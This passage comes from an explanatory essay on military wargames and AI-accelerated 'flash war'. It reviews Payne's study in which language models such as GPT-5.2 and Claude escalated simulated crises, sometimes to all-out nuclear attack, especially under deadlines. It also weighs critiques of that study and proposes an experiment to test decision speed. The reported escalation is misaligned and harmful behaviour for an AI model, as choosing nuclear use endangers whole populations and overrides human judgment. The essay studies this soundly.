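Payne also gave each action at the nuclear level a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model intended, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was a mistake. A game with ten such actions would have a 40 to 80 percent chance of at least one accident. Models launched an all-out nuclear attack three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated a lesser action chosen by GPT-5.2. This shows how an error can be disastrous when both sides are already close to total war, but Payne chose how often errors occurred.

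Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, praise Payne's design but argue that games between language models show how language models behave and provide little evidence of how people would. They suspect that the models escalate partly because of the texts used to train them. Classic works on nuclear strategy concentrate on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

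Their objection is weaker for a flash war, because software really would be making the moves. But the software controlling a drone swarm or a ship's missiles would probably have little in common with a chatbot that writes several paragraphs about its opponent's credibility before acting.

### Deadlines and turns

Payne found that deadlines changed the models' behaviour. Nine games were open-ended, and twelve had a deadline set by the scenario. On Payne's escalation scale, tactical nuclear use begins at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000. GPT-5.2's highest level in each game had a median of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline.

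A deadline in these games meant that few turns remained. The models did not have to think any faster on each turn, so the games don't show that having less time to think makes a decision-maker more aggressive. A side that is losing on the last turn has little reason to hold back, even if it has a week to consider its move. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so their effect can't be fully separated from the rest of each scenario. But he thinks the deadlines were the main cause, because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios.

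Most wargames have a similar limitation because they are played in turns. A turn may represent a day or several months, and every player gets one move in it. Such games can show what people or models choose, but a player who decides in two seconds has no advantage over one who takes an hour unless the designer adds one.

| Game | What differed between runs or sides | Did the game test decision speed? |
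|---|---|---|
| RAND | How much each side automated | No, fast machines were part of the scenario |
| National Security Institute | Human-led or AI-led council | No |
| Tarraf and colleagues | Type of vehicle | Only through the rules for each vehicle |
| Expert study cited by Payne | Human or simulated players | No |
| Drinkall | Model and region | No |
| Payne | Models, scenarios and deadlines | No, only the number of turns left |

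The Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* criticizes four American games about future technology that its author attended, at least one of which the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored. The author says the value of speed was "embedded as an assumption" in the games, when they should have tested it. Other participants often argued that automated systems would get inside the enemy's decision cycle, which persuaded the author at the time. The author later worried that these systems would be easier to hack, so an enemy might turn a fast network against its owner.

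This is one person's memory of games from about a decade earlier, in an article that argues for keeping more human skills, but game designers do face the problem it describes. If umpires award each battle to the side with the faster network, that side will win, and officers may later cite the game as evidence that speed wins. Players have limited opportunity to object. The Hoover Institution (2023) told participants in a game about a US-Chinese crisis to respect the rules even if parts seemed unrealistic, which is sensible if the game is to finish on time.

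Schneider's wargames show how quickly a scenario's assumptions can become outdated. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing in one of these games, which was set in May 2026. Its AI capabilities had still felt futuristic when Schneider began running it.

### A game that would test speed

To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need to replace turns with a running clock and change only the time available. A suitable experiment might work like this:

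1. Every group gets the same crisis, forces, aims and information, and the researchers assign groups to conditions at random.
2. Half the groups have 30 seconds to respond to each event, and the other half have ten minutes.
3. Within each half, people choose the responses in some groups and software chooses them in the others, with a person able to stop it. The software follows identical rules at both speeds, with a delay added in the slower version.
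4. Missiles, ships and aircraft take realistic times to move and reload.
5. The same false alarms occur at the same points in every game.
6. The researchers record which alarms lead to an attack, and whether anyone stops the exchange.

If the software groups escalated equally often at both speeds, the software's rules would be the problem, as with the textbook prices. If they escalated less with the delay, the extra time would have helped, probably by letting the supervisors step in. The groups in which people choose the responses would instead test an idea Horowitz takes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that hurried leaders rely on quick, intuitive judgments instead of slower reasoning.

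Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 20 percent of the slow games and 40 percent of the fast ones end in war. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 80 games in each condition, or 320 across all four. With two teams of five in every game, that is 3,200 people if nobody plays twice.

The software groups could be much smaller, because each side needs only a supervisor. Researchers could also run thousands of games without supervisors to find out which combinations of rules cause runaway escalation. Ideally they would use the programs that armed forces intend to deploy. An army can test its own software against itself, but it would have to guess how the enemy's software behaves.
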